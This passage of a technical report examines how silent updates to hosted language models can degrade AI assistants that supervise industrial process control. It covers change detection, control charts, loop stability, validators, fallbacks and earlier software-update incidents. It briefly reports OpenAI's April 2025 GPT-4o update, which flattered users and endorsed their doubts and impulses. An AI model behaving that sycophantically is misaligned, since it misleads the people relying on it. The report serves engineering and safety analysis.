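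B3IT first sends many very short prompts, each three times, at the lowest temperature the API allows. It picks five of the prompts that produce more than one answer and records 50 answers to each as a reference. At every later check, it sends each of the five prompts three times and compares the new answers with the reference. If a prompt has two equally likely answers, all three new answers will match one time in four by chance, so a single prompt isn't enough.

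On altered copies of nine small models, B3IT reached an AUC of 0.9 at a cost of $2.20 a year for hourly checks. The best competing method that also uses only text output reached 0.88 and cost $67 a year. On commercial services, the researchers found border inputs on up to 78 percent of 131 endpoints. The search failed completely on two endpoints that hide the model's reasoning, because the user never receives the first token of output.

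They also monitored 53 endpoints once a day for 23 days and found lasting changes on eight, a rate of about 2.4 changes per endpoint per year. This is nearly three times the rate in the earlier study, but the two rates are hard to compare because the methods differ in sensitivity and the 53 endpoints were mostly cheap ones, which an automation supplier might not choose.

One of the eight has a documented cause. On 29 January 2026, the hosting company Together AI redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512, a different model with about twice as many weights. Together AI listed the redirect in its changelog.

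Each endpoint needs its own set of border inputs, and after a change the user may have to search for a new set. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) describes a system that instead sends one fixed set of ordinary questions to every endpoint. It accumulates evidence as a running score, designed so that checking it every day does not raise the risk of a false alarm. With an ordinary significance test, someone who tests an unchanged model every day at the 5 percent level should expect a false alarm about every three weeks.

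### What providers have said about their own changes

Monitoring from outside can show when a hosted model changed, but not why. Providers sometimes publish the reasons, but mostly for changes that went wrong in public, so their accounts can't be used to estimate how often changes happen.

In late April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users and endorsed their doubts and impulses. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company released the update on Thursday 24 and Friday 25 April. By Sunday the problem was clear, and late that night engineers changed the system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday they started to restore an earlier version, which took about 24 hours. A user who asked the same question on Wednesday, on Saturday and early on Monday could have used three different configurations, all called GPT-4o.

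The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's standard tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version liked it. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy and released the update anyway. It did not announce the update beforehand because it expected the effect to be subtle. OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT in less than a year, or about one every ten weeks. The account does not cover the API, which an automation supplier would normally use.

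Anthropic's faults of August and September 2025 did reach API customers. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) summarises the company's postmortem, which traced the trouble to the software and hardware that serve the models:

- A routing error affected 16 percent of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 in the worst hour, on 31 August.
- A wrongly configured server corrupted some output from Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 on 25 to 28 August, and from Sonnet 4 until 2 September.
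- A fault in a compiler, the software that translates programs into instructions for a chip, disturbed the choice of tokens in Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks.

Anthropic said it never lowers quality because of demand or server load, and nothing in the account contradicts that. But an assistant that gives a wrong temperature because of a compiler fault misleads a customer as much as one that gives it because the provider switched to a cheaper model.

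Anthropic's public notices became accurate only gradually. *Model output quality* (2025), the incident log on its status page, dates the first bug to 5 August. The company described two faults there on 9 September, added another affected model on the 12th and linked to the full postmortem on the 17th, six weeks after the first bug appeared. It had already reported one episode in August, in a notice quoted by the software developer Willison (2025) in *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality*. Anthropic blamed a new version of its serving software for 56.5 hours of poorer answers from Opus 4.1. Willison found this notable because complaints about declining quality often turn out to be unfounded.

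The closest comparable account from 2026 is Anthropic's report on Claude Code, whose three causes the previous section described. It also shows how long a provider can take to find its own mistake. Anthropic began investigating complaints in early March and fixed the last problem on 20 April. At first it couldn't distinguish the complaints from normal variation in user feedback, and neither its tests nor its employees' use reproduced the problem. The bug that deleted earlier reasoning had passed human and automated code reviews, and two unrelated internal experiments helped hide it. A message in the product had explained one of the three changes, the lower default for reasoning, so that change was not silent.

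InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints to Three Overlapping Product Changes* (2026) mentions one user who audited 6,852 of their own session files and showed that Claude Code's behaviour had changed.

OpenAI noticed the sycophancy problem in GPT‑4o within about two days. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. Few industrial products will produce that much feedback. If an update affects only how a model reads steam pressures, the plants that use the model and check for changes may be the first to notice.

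### What a plant can do with its own records

A plant owner without access to the API can still log every recommendation the assistant makes. Factories have long used control charts to detect when a machine starts producing different parts, and the same charts work on recommended setpoints.

In the example reactor, a hosted model recommends a setpoint every 15 minutes. Over a reference month, the recommendations average 79 °C with a standard deviation of 0.5 °C. An update then lowers the average by one standard deviation, to 78.5 °C.

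The simplest chart raises an alarm when a single value lies more than three standard deviations from the reference average, here below 77.5 or above 80.5 °C. After the update, each recommendation has about a 2.3 percent chance of falling outside these limits. The first alarm therefore comes after about 44 samples (1/0.023) on average, or 11 hours at four samples an hour.

A cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart is faster because it adds up small deviations. Chauvin and colleagues suggest trying it on log probabilities as well. To detect a fall, the engineer calculates:

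Cₜ = max(0, Cₜ₋₁ + zₜ − k)

Here zₜ is how many standard deviations the latest value is below the reference average, and k is an allowance for ordinary variation. The chart raises an alarm when C exceeds a limit h. A second sum, with the sign of z reversed, detects a rise. Common choices are k = 0.5 and h = 5.

Suppose the first three recommendations after the update are 78.4, 78.7 and 78.3 °C, which are 1.2, 0.6 and 1.4 standard deviations below the average. Subtracting 0.5 from each deviation and adding the results in turn raises C from 0 to 0.7, then 0.8, then 1.7. No single value is unusual, but the sum is rising. It gains 0.5 per sample on average, so it takes about ten samples, or 2.6 hours, to pass 5.

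The average times for other shifts follow from the same calculation, with samples 15 minutes apart:

| Shift in the average | Three-sigma chart | CUSUM (k = 0.5, h = 5) |
|---|---|---|
| None (false alarm) | 370 samples, 3.9 days | 465 samples, 4.8 days |
| 0.5 standard deviations | 155 samples, 39 hours | 38 samples, 9.5 hours |
| 1 standard deviation | 44 samples, 11 hours | 10 samples, 2.6 hours |
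| 2 standard deviations | 6.3 samples, 1.6 hours | 4.0 samples, 1 hour |
| 3 standard deviations | 2.0 samples, 30 minutes | 2.6 samples, 39 minutes |

A false alarm every four or five days is tolerable on one chart, but twenty charts would produce four or five a day, and operators would soon ignore them. Raising h from 5 to 8 is worthwhile for most plants because it lengthens the average gap between false alarms on a CUSUM chart to roughly 100 days, while the time to detect a shift of one standard deviation rises only from 2.6 to about 4 hours.

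These figures hold only if the recommendations follow a normal distribution with a known average and standard deviation, and the shift is sudden and lasting and leaves the spread unchanged. Each value must also be independent of the one before, which is the least realistic assumption. A tank that is warm at 14:00 is usually still warm at 14:15, so similar recommendations come in runs, and a CUSUM chart will raise more false alarms than the table gives. Data drift could also trigger the chart.

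Replaying old cases, as the previous section described, avoids most of these problems. Every 15 minutes, the plant's software could send the assistant one set of readings recorded in March and chart the difference between the new recommendation and the March average for that case. This requires a product that accepts recorded data and a contract that allows such tests.

Replay also helps with rare events. If an update changes the model's advice only when the reaction starts to generate dangerous heat, a chart of live recommendations could show no change until an emergency a year later. Replaying ten recorded emergencies every day could reveal the change within a day.

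Assistants that answer in sentences need a different measure, such as the length of the answer, the share of refusals or the share of answers that contain "call an engineer". When GPT-4's results on prime numbers got much worse in the 2023 study, its average answer also shrank from 638 characters to 4, so a chart of answer lengths would have revealed the change without anyone checking the arithmetic.

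### A change may be harmless

An alarm, like the drift probability D, responds to any change, for better or worse. If the average recommendation drops from 79 to 78.5 °C, the plant may save steam, or the reaction may slow down and leave unreacted material in the product. The chart looks the same in both cases, and only someone who knows the reactor can tell whether the change is harmful.

The most sensitive detectors also react to trivial changes. In one case at the hosting company Chutes, the decoded tokens changed while their probabilities stayed the same, which Chauvin and colleagues attribute to a superficial change in the tokenizer. Their method would also detect a single training step on one example, which would probably not affect how a model controls a steam valve.

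The cause of a change in behaviour is often uncertain. In a small test by Chishti and colleagues, database code from Claude Sonnet 4 passed every check one day and failed a safe-encoding check the next. They suspect a silent change in the serving infrastructure, but chance is equally plausible, because they ran each prompt only three to five times and some other prompts passed on one run and failed on the next.

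A simple alarm is therefore most useful as a trigger for a more thorough check. When it goes off, an engineer can replay a larger set of recorded cases several times each, pick out those where the advice has changed by more than its usual variation, and judge that advice against what the reactor needed. If 12 out of 200 cases differ, the engineer can read them in an afternoon. It is better to do this before a new version reaches the control room, but a plant that gets no notice has to do it afterwards.

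The lack of an alarm is weak evidence that the model hasn't changed. Suppose an update makes the model recommend 1 °C more when the tank is hot and 1 °C less when it is cool, which is the wrong way round. If the tank is hot as often as it is cool, the average recommendation stays at 79 °C. A CUSUM chart of that average would be slow to signal the change, even though the assistant would be giving bad advice in both cases.

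## What a changed model does inside a control loop

In a control loop, each correction affects the next measurement, and the model then responds to that measurement. A small change in the size of the corrections it recommends can therefore destabilise a process that used to settle, so that its swings grow every few hours.

### One update to the example reactor

Suppose a hosted model supervises the reactor. Once an hour it receives an analysis of the product and adjusts the temperature setpoint, aiming to keep the share of unreacted raw material at 5 percent. Raising the setpoint by 1 °C lowers that share by 1 percentage point within the hour. (The reactor's figures are again invented.)

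Let eₙ be the error in hour n, the measured share minus 5. If the model raises the setpoint by g degrees for each point of error, every step removes a fraction g of the error:

eₙ₊₁ = (1 − g) × eₙ

The error shrinks as long as 1 − g is between −1 and 1, so the loop is stable for g between 0 and 2. When g is between 1 and 2, each correction overshoots, so the error changes sign every hour as it shrinks.

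Now a new batch of raw material raises the unreacted share to 5.5 percent. With the old model's g of 0.6, the error falls from 0.5 to 0.2 and then 0.08. An update that raises g to 1.1 does better on this test, taking the error from 0.5 to −0.05 and then 0.005.

Most plants have some delay, however. If the analyser needs an hour to process a sample, the model corrects the error of an hour ago:

eₙ₊₁ = eₙ − g × eₙ₋₁

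If the error is multiplied by the same number z every hour, the equation becomes z² − z + g = 0. When g is above 0.25, both solutions are complex numbers with magnitude √g, so the error oscillates and its swings grow or shrink by a factor of √g each hour. The new limit is therefore g = 1, and the loop is stable only if g is below it.

With the old version, the swings are multiplied by √0.6, or about 0.77, every hour, so they lose almost a quarter of their size. With the new version, the factor is √1.1, or about 1.049, so the swings grow by about 5 percent an hour and double in about 14.5 hours.

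| Hours after the new batch | Unreacted material, old version (g = 0.6) | Unreacted material, new version (g = 1.1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.5% | 5.5% |
| 3 | 4.9% | 4.4% |
| 6 | 5.0% | 5.7% |
| 9 | 5.0% | 4.2% |
| 12 | 5.0% | 6.0% |
| 15 | 5.0% | 3.8% |
| 18 | 5.0% | 6.3% |

The new version's mistake is visible only in the sequence of its recommendations. An operator who reviewed any single one would probably approve it. The latest analysis shows too much unreacted material, so the model raises the temperature, and in the first 12 hours it never moves the setpoint by more than 1 °C at a time.

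A control chart of the average recommendation could miss it too, because the swings largely cancel out. A better check is to plot each recommended change against the error that prompted it. The slope estimates g, and an engineer can compare the slopes before and after a suspected update. The slope is only a rough summary, because a language model has no fixed g. Its response may depend on the size of the error or the wording of the request.

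The 2026 survey *Large Language Models in the Loop* treats the model as a slow outer layer that resets the parameters of a fast conventional controller. If that controller tolerates disturbances and the model's error has a known bound, the process stays within a range that widens with the bound and with the time between calls to the model. For a hosted model, the error bound is the weak point, because tests of the old version don't establish one for the new version.

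### Less visible routes to harm

A slower model adds delay even if its advice is unchanged. With two steps of delay in the example, the limit on g falls to about 0.62, and even the old version would barely settle. Hourly decisions leave plenty of time for a reply, but faster loops don't. *Autonomous Control Leveraging LLMs* (Vyas and Mercangöz, 2025) reports an average of 34 seconds per decision on physical equipment in a laboratory heating experiment, with a range from 11 to 73 seconds. On a 30-second cycle, the average decision would arrive a step late. An update that makes a model reason for longer could cause the same delay in a loop that used to keep up.

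Changes of unit are dangerous when both values look plausible. If the model switches from Celsius to Fahrenheit, the control system will reject a setpoint of 176 because it lies outside the limits. But a pressure of 3 bar above atmospheric is about 4 bar absolute, and a control system with limits of 2 to 5 bar would accept either number.

A change in the format of a model's answers can stop the software from reading them. Rosenthal (2026), in *Safety-Gated Agentic Supervisory Control on a Coupled Distillation Benchmark*, required replies in a fixed machine-readable format. Two of the candidate models did not keep to it: Nemotron-3-Ultra failed in every one of its 20 trial runs, and GLM-5.2 in every one of its 10.

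Refusals usually leave the last setpoint in place. That is harmless when the process is steady, but the questions a safety filter is most likely to block, such as how to vent a toxic gas, come up when the operator needs help quickly. An omission is harder to notice than a refusal, because everything on the screen is true and the operator has no bad advice to reject. For example, an assistant that used to condense forty alarms into five lines might, in a new version, condense them into three and leave out a failing coolant pump.

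An operator who has accepted hundreds of good recommendations gets into the habit of trusting them and has little reason to examine the next one closely. A silent update gives the operator no sign that the old version's record is no longer relevant.

### Why the safety margin shrinks

The safety instrumented system still shuts off the steam at 95 °C, whatever the model recommends. It does not fully cancel the effect of a worse model, because it sometimes fails, and a worse model calls on it more often. Safety engineers estimate the result by multiplication:

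accidents per year = upsets per year × probability that the safety system fails when needed

Suppose the reactor has one dangerous upset every ten years on average, and the safety system fails once in 100 demands. The plant would then average one accident every 1,000 years. If an update causes ten times as many upsets, that becomes one every 100 years, even though the safety system is unchanged and has passed all its tests.

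Operators can end up accepting dangerous advice ten times as often without a drastic change in the model. Suppose the old version gave dangerous advice once in 200 recommendations and operators rejected 80 percent of it, so they accepted dangerous advice once in 1,000 recommendations. If the new version gives it once in 50, and operators who have come to trust the assistant reject only half, they accept it once in 100.

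To return to one accident in 1,000 years, the plant would need a safety system that fails only once in 1,000 demands, which usually means more sensors and valves. The simple formula is meant for safety systems needed at most about once a year, with regular tests in between. If a model caused upsets every month, a different calculation would be needed.

### Experiments with language models in control

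Researchers have tested language models as controllers mostly on simulated plants and small laboratory equipment. The results suggest that models can do useful supervisory work, but that well-tuned conventional control often does it better.

In their heating experiment, Vyas and Mercangöz used models to hold the average temperature of two small heaters while a fan cooled one of them. They compared the models with PID, the conventional type of control used in the example reactor. On the physical equipment, the average error was 0.76 degrees with PID and 1.03 with GPT-3.5. In a simulation of the same equipment, it was 0.21 with PID and 0.62 with GPT-3.5.

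The models reasoned unreliably about physics. One model's prediction of a heater's temperature 30 seconds ahead was 3.3 degrees too high, and some reasoning ignored heat losses. Limits on heater power would not catch such errors, because a command based on a wrong prediction can still fall within those limits.

Rosenthal simulated a distillation column, which separates a liquid into two products by boiling. DeepSeek-V4-Flash set purity targets every five minutes, and a conventional controller carried them out. The baseline was model predictive control (MPC), which uses a mathematical model of the column to plan several moves ahead. The language model cut the largest accumulated errors by almost two-thirds when the column had to reach its targets from unusual starting conditions. But those errors were about ten times larger than with MPC alone when the column was already on target and only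 had to withstand a disturbance.

The broadest test used a simulated chemical plant called the Tennessee Eastman process, a standard problem in control research. In *Bounded Supervisory Autonomy With Large Reasoning Models for Abnormal Situation Management*, Alhazmi (2026) let models change setpoints, switch on control loops that engineers had prepared, or start approved procedures, but not move valves directly. The 13 scenarios, run three times each, covered disturbances, changes of production target and cases where the right decision was to do nothing.

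| Supervisor | Runs without a shutdown | Unnecessary interventions | Average production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic control only | 24 of 39 | 0 of 15 | 754 m³ |
| Full conventional control | 39 of 39 | 0 of 15 | 1,123 m³ |
| Script with nine alarm rules | 39 of 39 | 4 of 15 | 961 m³ |
| Claude Sonnet 5, high reasoning effort | 39 of 39 | 9 of 15 | 999 m³ |
| Claude Sonnet 5, low reasoning effort | 38 of 39 | 7 of 15 | 987 m³ |
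| GLM-5.2 | 37 of 39 | 12 of 15 | 1,001 m³ |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 39 of 39 | 12 of 15 | 1,058 m³ |

Every model prevented most of the shutdowns that occurred under basic control. A simple script did as well, and full conventional control also produced more. The models' advantage over the script was in diagnosis. The primary model, Sonnet 5 at high effort, had identified the right cause by the end of 26 of 39 runs, compared with 3 for the script.

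The unnecessary interventions matter for the accident calculation above because a model that acts on a healthy process can cause an upset. One of these interventions shut the plant down. If a plant owner's safety calculation also counts the upsets a model prevents, an update that removes this benefit makes the plant more dangerous than calculated, even if the model never causes an upset.

All these figures are probably optimistic for a real plant. The forecasting tool that Alhazmi gave the models, and used to check their proposals, had access to the exact state of the simulated process and the current disturbance.

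Small models that can run inside the plant need training for the task. *Closed-Loop Control with Rule-Aligned Small Language Models and Multi-Agent Self-Correction* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a model with 1.5 billion weights that chose among five levels of heating and cooling for a simulated room. It agreed with expert rules 39.5 percent of the time before training and 91.5 percent afterwards. Just renaming the label for heating power from Q to F reduced agreement to 74.1 percent. The temperature still stayed in range 95 percent of the time, because it changes slowly enough that many wrong choices have little effect.

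*Large Language Models for Control* (2025), which reports tests of models that issue actuator commands in a physical greenhouse, describes easy updating as an advantage because a model can take in updated procedures or web resources without anyone rewriting the control algorithm. This is convenient for an experimental greenhouse, but it undermines the commissioning tests that a plant relies on.

### When one model replaces another

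None of these experiments tested a change of model while the controller was running a process. Rosenthal comes closest to discussing this, listing silent updates among the reasons closed commercial services are harder to reproduce than models with published weights. The nearest evidence comes from studies that gave different models the same task.

*From Detection to Action* (Vyas, Gill and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4o-mini and its successor GPT-4.1-mini on simulated equipment faults, keeping the rest of the software the same. *Integrating Large Language Model Agents with Digital Twins for Industrial Autonomous Systems* (Xia, 2026) compared how five models chose the next command in 100 situations from a small automated production system. This is manufacturing, not process control, but the task separates routine operation from exceptions such as missing parts and failed sensors.

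| Study | Task | One model | Another model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vyas and Mercangöz | Simulated heaters, average error | GPT-3.5: 0.62 degrees | GPT-4o: 0.82 degrees |
| Vyas and colleagues | Mixing unit, successful runs | GPT-4o-mini: 51 of 60 | GPT-4.1-mini: 60 of 60 |
| Vyas and colleagues | Reactor with a stuck cooling valve | GPT-4o-mini: 4 of 10 | GPT-4.1-mini: 10 of 10 |
| Vyas and colleagues | Reactor with fouled cooling surfaces | GPT-4o-mini: 9 of 10 | GPT-4.1-mini: 8 of 10 |
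| Xia | Routine commands | Llama-3-70B: 87% correct | GPT-4o: 100% correct |
| Xia | Exceptions | Llama-3-70B: 50% correct | GPT-4o: 41% correct |

GPT-4.1-mini was clearly better overall, and a plant that moved to it would have gained. It did worse on the fouled reactor by one run, which is too small a difference to mean anything. In Xia's comparison, GPT-4o had the highest overall score, at 81 percent, but the much smaller Qwen2-7B did best on exceptions, with 69 percent. This difference is also too small to rely on, since the percentages imply about 32 exceptions and a gap of three between the two models. Still, a plant that chose by overall score could end up with a worse model for the situations that matter most.

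A wrong command can come with a sensible explanation. When a conveyor in Xia's test failed to move forward, the correct response was to alert a supervisor. A model instead issued a command to reverse the conveyor to clear a possible jam, and human raters gave its reasoning three out of five.

Rosenthal found larger differences between models. On the task of reaching targets from unusual conditions, 767 of 800 runs failed with Nemotron-3-Super, against about 416 with DeepSeek-V4-Flash. On disturbances, Nemotron's errors were less than twice those of MPC, while DeepSeek's were ten times those of MPC. The two models also ran with different randomness and reasoning settings, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the weights. Rosenthal tried to switch off DeepSeek-V4-Flash's reasoning, but the hosting company's software didn't apply the setting.

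An earlier candidate with 49 billion weights passed Rosenthal's single-question tests but then failed to control the column over several steps. A plant that tests a new version only with separate questions could discover the same kind of failure only after the switch.

Other changes around the model had large effects too:

- **The system prompt.** DeepSeek-V4-Flash sometimes treated a disturbed column as the new specification and moved its targets to follow it. This happened in 6 of 10 runs at one operating point. After Rosenthal added a single clarifying instruction, it happened in none.
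- **The data in the request.** Alhazmi first gave the model its production targets and measurements separately. In one scenario the product stayed 13.6 percentage points off its target composition. When the summary also stated the difference between the two, the gap fell to 0.2 points.
- **The reasoning effort.** Claude Sonnet 5 at low effort misread one disturbance as a sticking valve and the plant shut down. At high effort it found the real cause. This is a single case, and on other measures the low setting did slightly better.

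Anthropic's reduction of the default reasoning effort in Claude Code was a change of the last kind.

### What limits can stop

The simplest safeguard is a clamp, such as limiting the reactor's setpoint to between 75 and 82 °C. This clamp takes effect about 20 hours after the new batch arrives and stops the swings from growing. The setpoint still moves between about 78.7 and 82 °C, and the share of unreacted material between about 3.5 and 6.8 percent.

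A rate limit restricts how far the setpoint can move in one step. If the reactor's control system limits changes to 0.5 °C an hour, the setpoint cycles between 80 and 81 °C and the unreacted share varies between 4.5 and 5.5 percent. The product may well remain saleable, but the loop is still unstable, and the smaller swings are harder to distinguish from ordinary variation.

Engineers can combine several limits on an agent's commands. *Narrow and Deep* (2026) describes a language-model agent that can change setpoints on an industrial air-drying plant. Every command passes through one piece of code, which checks whether the agent may change that setpoint, whether the value is in range and whether a person has recently intervened. The code also limits the size of each change, the change per hour and the cumulative change, and enforces a wait between changes.

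In the reactor with the rate limit, a cumulative cap on the setpoint's net change would miss the oscillation, because the setpoint never ends up more than 1 °C from where it started. A cap that adds up every move in either direction would catch it, because the setpoint travels 8 °C a day in total.

These limits work equally well for any version of a model because they don't depend on how it reached its answer. However, a wrong answer can still fall within them. If the reactor needs 80 °C and the model recommends 77 °C, a clamp of 75 to 82 °C lets the value through. A tighter range would block more mistakes, but also the larger moves that an unusual situation may require.

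### What validators can stop

A validator checks each proposal before the control system carries it out. It may apply written rules, simulate the consequences or use another language model to review the proposal.

Rosenthal's validator copies the state of the column, simulates the next 30 minutes under the proposed targets and checks nine constraints. This worked well against runs where the model followed the disturbed column. At one operating point, the accumulated error in the worst runs fell from 11.46 to 0.77. But the early steps of the drift all passed, because each was safe for the next 30 minutes. By the time the validator intervened, it restored a target that had already drifted, because that was the last one it had accepted. None of the runs that Rosenthal checked returned to specification within the hour.

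Longer simulations delay this problem but don't solve it. Alhazmi's validator simulated six hours ahead and compared each action with doing nothing. Three of the 156 runs with models still ended in a shutdown caused by actions that had each passed validation. In one, the feed composition was varying in a way that basic control could handle alone, but GLM-5.2 diagnosed a compound fault and took five actions in less than six hours. Together, these actions started a slow oscillation that drained a vessel about seven hours after the last action.

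As in the reactor example, the sequence was unacceptable even though each step was acceptable. Alhazmi therefore recommends checking sequences of actions and blocking any intervention when the forecast shows the process will stay within its limits and on target without one.

A validator can also be too strict. Of the 590 proposals that Rosenthal's validator blocked, 534 failed the same check because the product's purity target was exactly at a safety limit. At one operating point, all 50 runs stopped at the first step. Operators may switch off a safeguard that behaves like this. The remedy is to set the target slightly inside the limit, a process decision that doesn't involve the model.

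Using a second language model as the validator is riskier than using fixed rules. *OperAItor* (2026) describes a simulated plant with 20 fault scenarios, 18 of which stopped production when no model intervened. When a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, proposed actions without validation, production stopped 13 times. Fixed checks reduced this to 7, while validation by a language model increased it to 15. If the validator is a hosted model, the provider can silently update it as well. If the proposing model and the validator use the same alias, a single update can introduce a mistake and prevent the validator from detecting it.

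Wang and colleagues took the opposite approach. Their validator contains expert rules that specify the right action for the heating system in every state. It rejects any other action the model proposes, and if the model keeps failing, the software uses the expert's action. This blocks every wrong action, but a plant with complete rules could follow them without a model. The case for a language model is strongest where the rules are incomplete, but a validator then has the least to check the model's proposals against.

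A middle course is to check whether an action is permissible without claiming to know the best one. *ADMITBench* (Misra, Vyas and colleagues, 2026) proposes testing the recommended action separately from the diagnosis, because a model can identify a cooling failure correctly and then recommend something that breaks a procedure or relies on a suspect sensor. The criteria are whether the evidence supports the action, whether the model has the authority to propose it and whether its simulated consequences are acceptable. A strong result on one criterion cannot offset failure on another. Valid answers include holding steady, verifying a reading and calling a person. The framework is a proposal, without results for particular models, but it addresses a real danger with updates, which is that a new version may recommend worse actions even if its diagnoses improve.

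### Falling back to conventional control

When a validator rejects a proposal, the software usually sends the model an explanation and asks again. This corrects occasional slips but not a consistent misunderstanding. With the reactor's cooling valve stuck, GPT-4.1-mini typically needed about two retries and succeeded every time. GPT-4o-mini used up its five retries in most runs, and no run that needed a retry succeeded. An update that introduced a consistent error would probably produce the second pattern, so a rising number of retries is worth recording.

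When the retries run out, Vyas and colleagues hand control to a fixed fallback policy and count the run as a failure of the model, even though the plant may keep operating. This is sensible for a plant too, because if the assistant's statistics included the fallback's successes, a worse version could look as good as the old one.

Keeping the last accepted setpoint is an easy fallback and gives the operator time, but Rosenthal's drifting targets show that this value may already be wrong. A setpoint that engineers have tested in advance is safer if it suits the current feed and load. Conventional advanced control is better still where it exists. In Alhazmi's experiment, it avoided every shutdown and produced more than any model. Rosenthal likewise suggests leaving routine control to MPC and using the language model only for larger target changes.

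A fallback also needs a trigger. Timeouts, refusals, unreadable replies and rejected setpoints can set it off automatically, but wrong advice within the limits will not. Alhazmi proposes comparing the measured process with the response that earlier actions should have produced, and handing over to fixed logic or an operator when the two diverge. In the reactor, the model might raise the setpoint by 0.6 °C and forecast that the share will return to 5 percent within two hours. If the share is still far from 5 percent after three such forecasts, the software can restore the tested setpoint without knowing whether an update, a sensor or the raw material caused the problem.

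## Software updates that disrupted control systems

Ordinary software updates disrupted control systems long before control rooms began using language models. None of the incidents below involved a hosted AI model, but they are useful for comparison because several of the updates got past protections that a plant might rely on, including a backup site and a setting that kept customers one version behind.

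### How many failures start with a change

The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, analysed 34 incidents in which a control system failed, including fatal crushings, gas releases and an acid spill. The shares below come from FM Link's *HSE publication helps FMs keep control systems safe* (2004), and the numbers of incidents are calculated from them.

| Primary cause | Share | Incidents |
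|---|---|---|
| Inadequate specification | 44% | 15 |
| Changes after commissioning | 20% | 7 |
| Design and implementation | 15% | 5 |
| Operation and maintenance | 15% | 5 |
| Installation and commissioning | 6% | 2 |

Seven of 34 incidents is a substantial share, about one in five, but the sample is small. HSE also chose the incidents as case studies of preventable defects, and even a random sample of that size would leave the true share plausibly anywhere between about 10 and 37 percent. The analysis dates from 1995, when few suppliers could have altered a plant's software remotely. *Out of control* (2003) kept it unchanged, although HSE considers the findings still valid. Software updates may account for only some of the seven incidents, because a plant's valves and wiring can also be changed after commissioning.

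The study therefore shows that later changes can break a control system that worked at commissioning, but it gives no failure rate for software updates. Its method of assigning one primary cause to each incident would also be hard to apply to most of the cases below, in which an update exposed an existing weakness.

### An update outside the control system

On the afternoon of 7 March 2008, Unit 2 of the Hatch nuclear plant in Georgia was at full power when it lost its feedwater, which replaces the water that boils off as steam. According to the plant's first account, in the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Event Notification Report for March 10, 2008*, the reactor shut down automatically when the water level had dropped to 3 inches above the gauge's zero mark. Two emergency cooling systems started when the level reached 35 inches below zero. The level fell to about 60 inches below zero,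 which left about 90 inches of water above the fuel, before the two systems restored it. The flow in one of them oscillated until operators switched it to manual control.

The plant was still investigating and at first gave no cause for the 48-hour shutdown. Three months later, *Cyber Incident Blamed for Nuclear Power Plant Shutdown* (Krebs, 2008), a Washington Post report, traced it to a software update. An engineer from Southern Company, which managed the plant's technology, had installed the update on one computer on the business network. That computer collected chemical and diagnostic data from one of the plant's main control systems, and the updated software kept the data on the two systems identical. When the computer restarted, it also reset the data on the control system.

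The two accounts differ on what happened after the reset. According to Krebs, the safety systems misinterpreted missing data as a drop in cooling water, but the NRC's notice describes an actual loss of feedwater and fall in the water level. The update may still have caused the shutdown, for example if the reset made the control system close a valve in the feedwater supply, but neither account establishes this. The link between the update and the reset is better supported, because a Southern Company spokeswoman told Krebs that the engineer had not known that restarting the business computer would force a similar reset on the control system.

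The company already knew that some computers on the two networks could exchange data in both directions, but it had not yet corrected this. After the shutdown, engineers physically removed the network connections between the affected servers.

An AI assistant on a business network could cause the same kind of trouble if it exchanges data with the control system. It is purely advisory only if the connection carries nothing back to the control system, though the plant owner may regard it as advisory anyway. Inspecting the connection would settle the question more reliably than reading the product's description, which can't establish what the connection carries.

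Even a shutdown that works as designed is expensive. Joe Weiss, a control-system security consultant whom Krebs interviewed, estimated that replacement electricity costs about $1 million a day, which would be $2 million for Hatch's two-day shutdown. Weiss also pointed out that every automatic shutdown places demands on the safety systems. Each one counts as another upset in the accident calculation from the previous section.

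### A backup with the same fault

Electricity grids use a control loop called automatic generation control. Every few seconds, software calculates the area control error, which is the gap between an area's scheduled and actual power exchange with its neighbours, corrected for the grid's frequency. It then sends new output targets to power stations to close the gap.

On 10 December 2019, a utility in western North America lost automatic generation control at two control centres within four minutes. *Loss of Automatic Generation Control During Routine Update* describes the case and comes from the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets reliability standards for the continent's grid. The utility ran generation control from one centre and kept the second ready to take over. Every week, its staff installed new software at the second centre, asked the dispatcher to switch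 control there, and then updated the first.

That week's version improved one alarm message, which alerted dispatchers to large changes in the utility's unplanned exchanges of power with its neighbours. The message had displayed only asterisks for values beyond 999 megawatts, so programmers widened each of its two number fields by one character. This lengthened the message from 79 to 81 characters, but the software had reserved space for only 80.

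The software ran normally for about 75 minutes after the switch to the second centre, until the exchange value rose from 71 to 338 megawatts. A change of more than 200 megawatts triggers the alarm. When the software processed it, it tried to write 81 characters into a space for 80, and the task that controlled generation stopped. Support staff couldn't restart the task and advised the dispatcher to return to the first centre. By then the first centre had the new software too, and the same task stopped there when it began processing the same alarm. The dispatcher told the power stations to stay at their current output.

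Programmers restored generation control by making the software ignore the alarm. Later that day they shortened the message to 72 characters.

A second control centre gives good protection against faults that occur separately. If each centre is out of action for one-thousandth of the time and their faults are independent, both are out together for one-millionth of the time. If just 1 percent of faults affect both at once, the figure rises to about 11 millionths, nearly all of it from the shared faults. An update that both centres receive on the same day can introduce such a fault. If the first centre had still been running the old software, it would have displayed the 79-character message without trouble. NERC therefore advises utilities to test every change first, however small, and to let it run long enough at one centre before they install it at the other.

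A plant that keeps a second AI assistant as a backup runs the same risk if both use the same model alias, and the plant has no old version to return to.

### A fault that did not appear in testing

Control computers also run security software, which vendors update often because new malware keeps appearing. NERC's *Loss of Energy Management System Functionality due to Server Resource Deadlock* (September 2022) describes how such updates disabled a utility's energy management system, which the utility uses to monitor and control its part of the grid. The system was unavailable for 31 minutes on one weekend and 81 minutes on the following Saturday.

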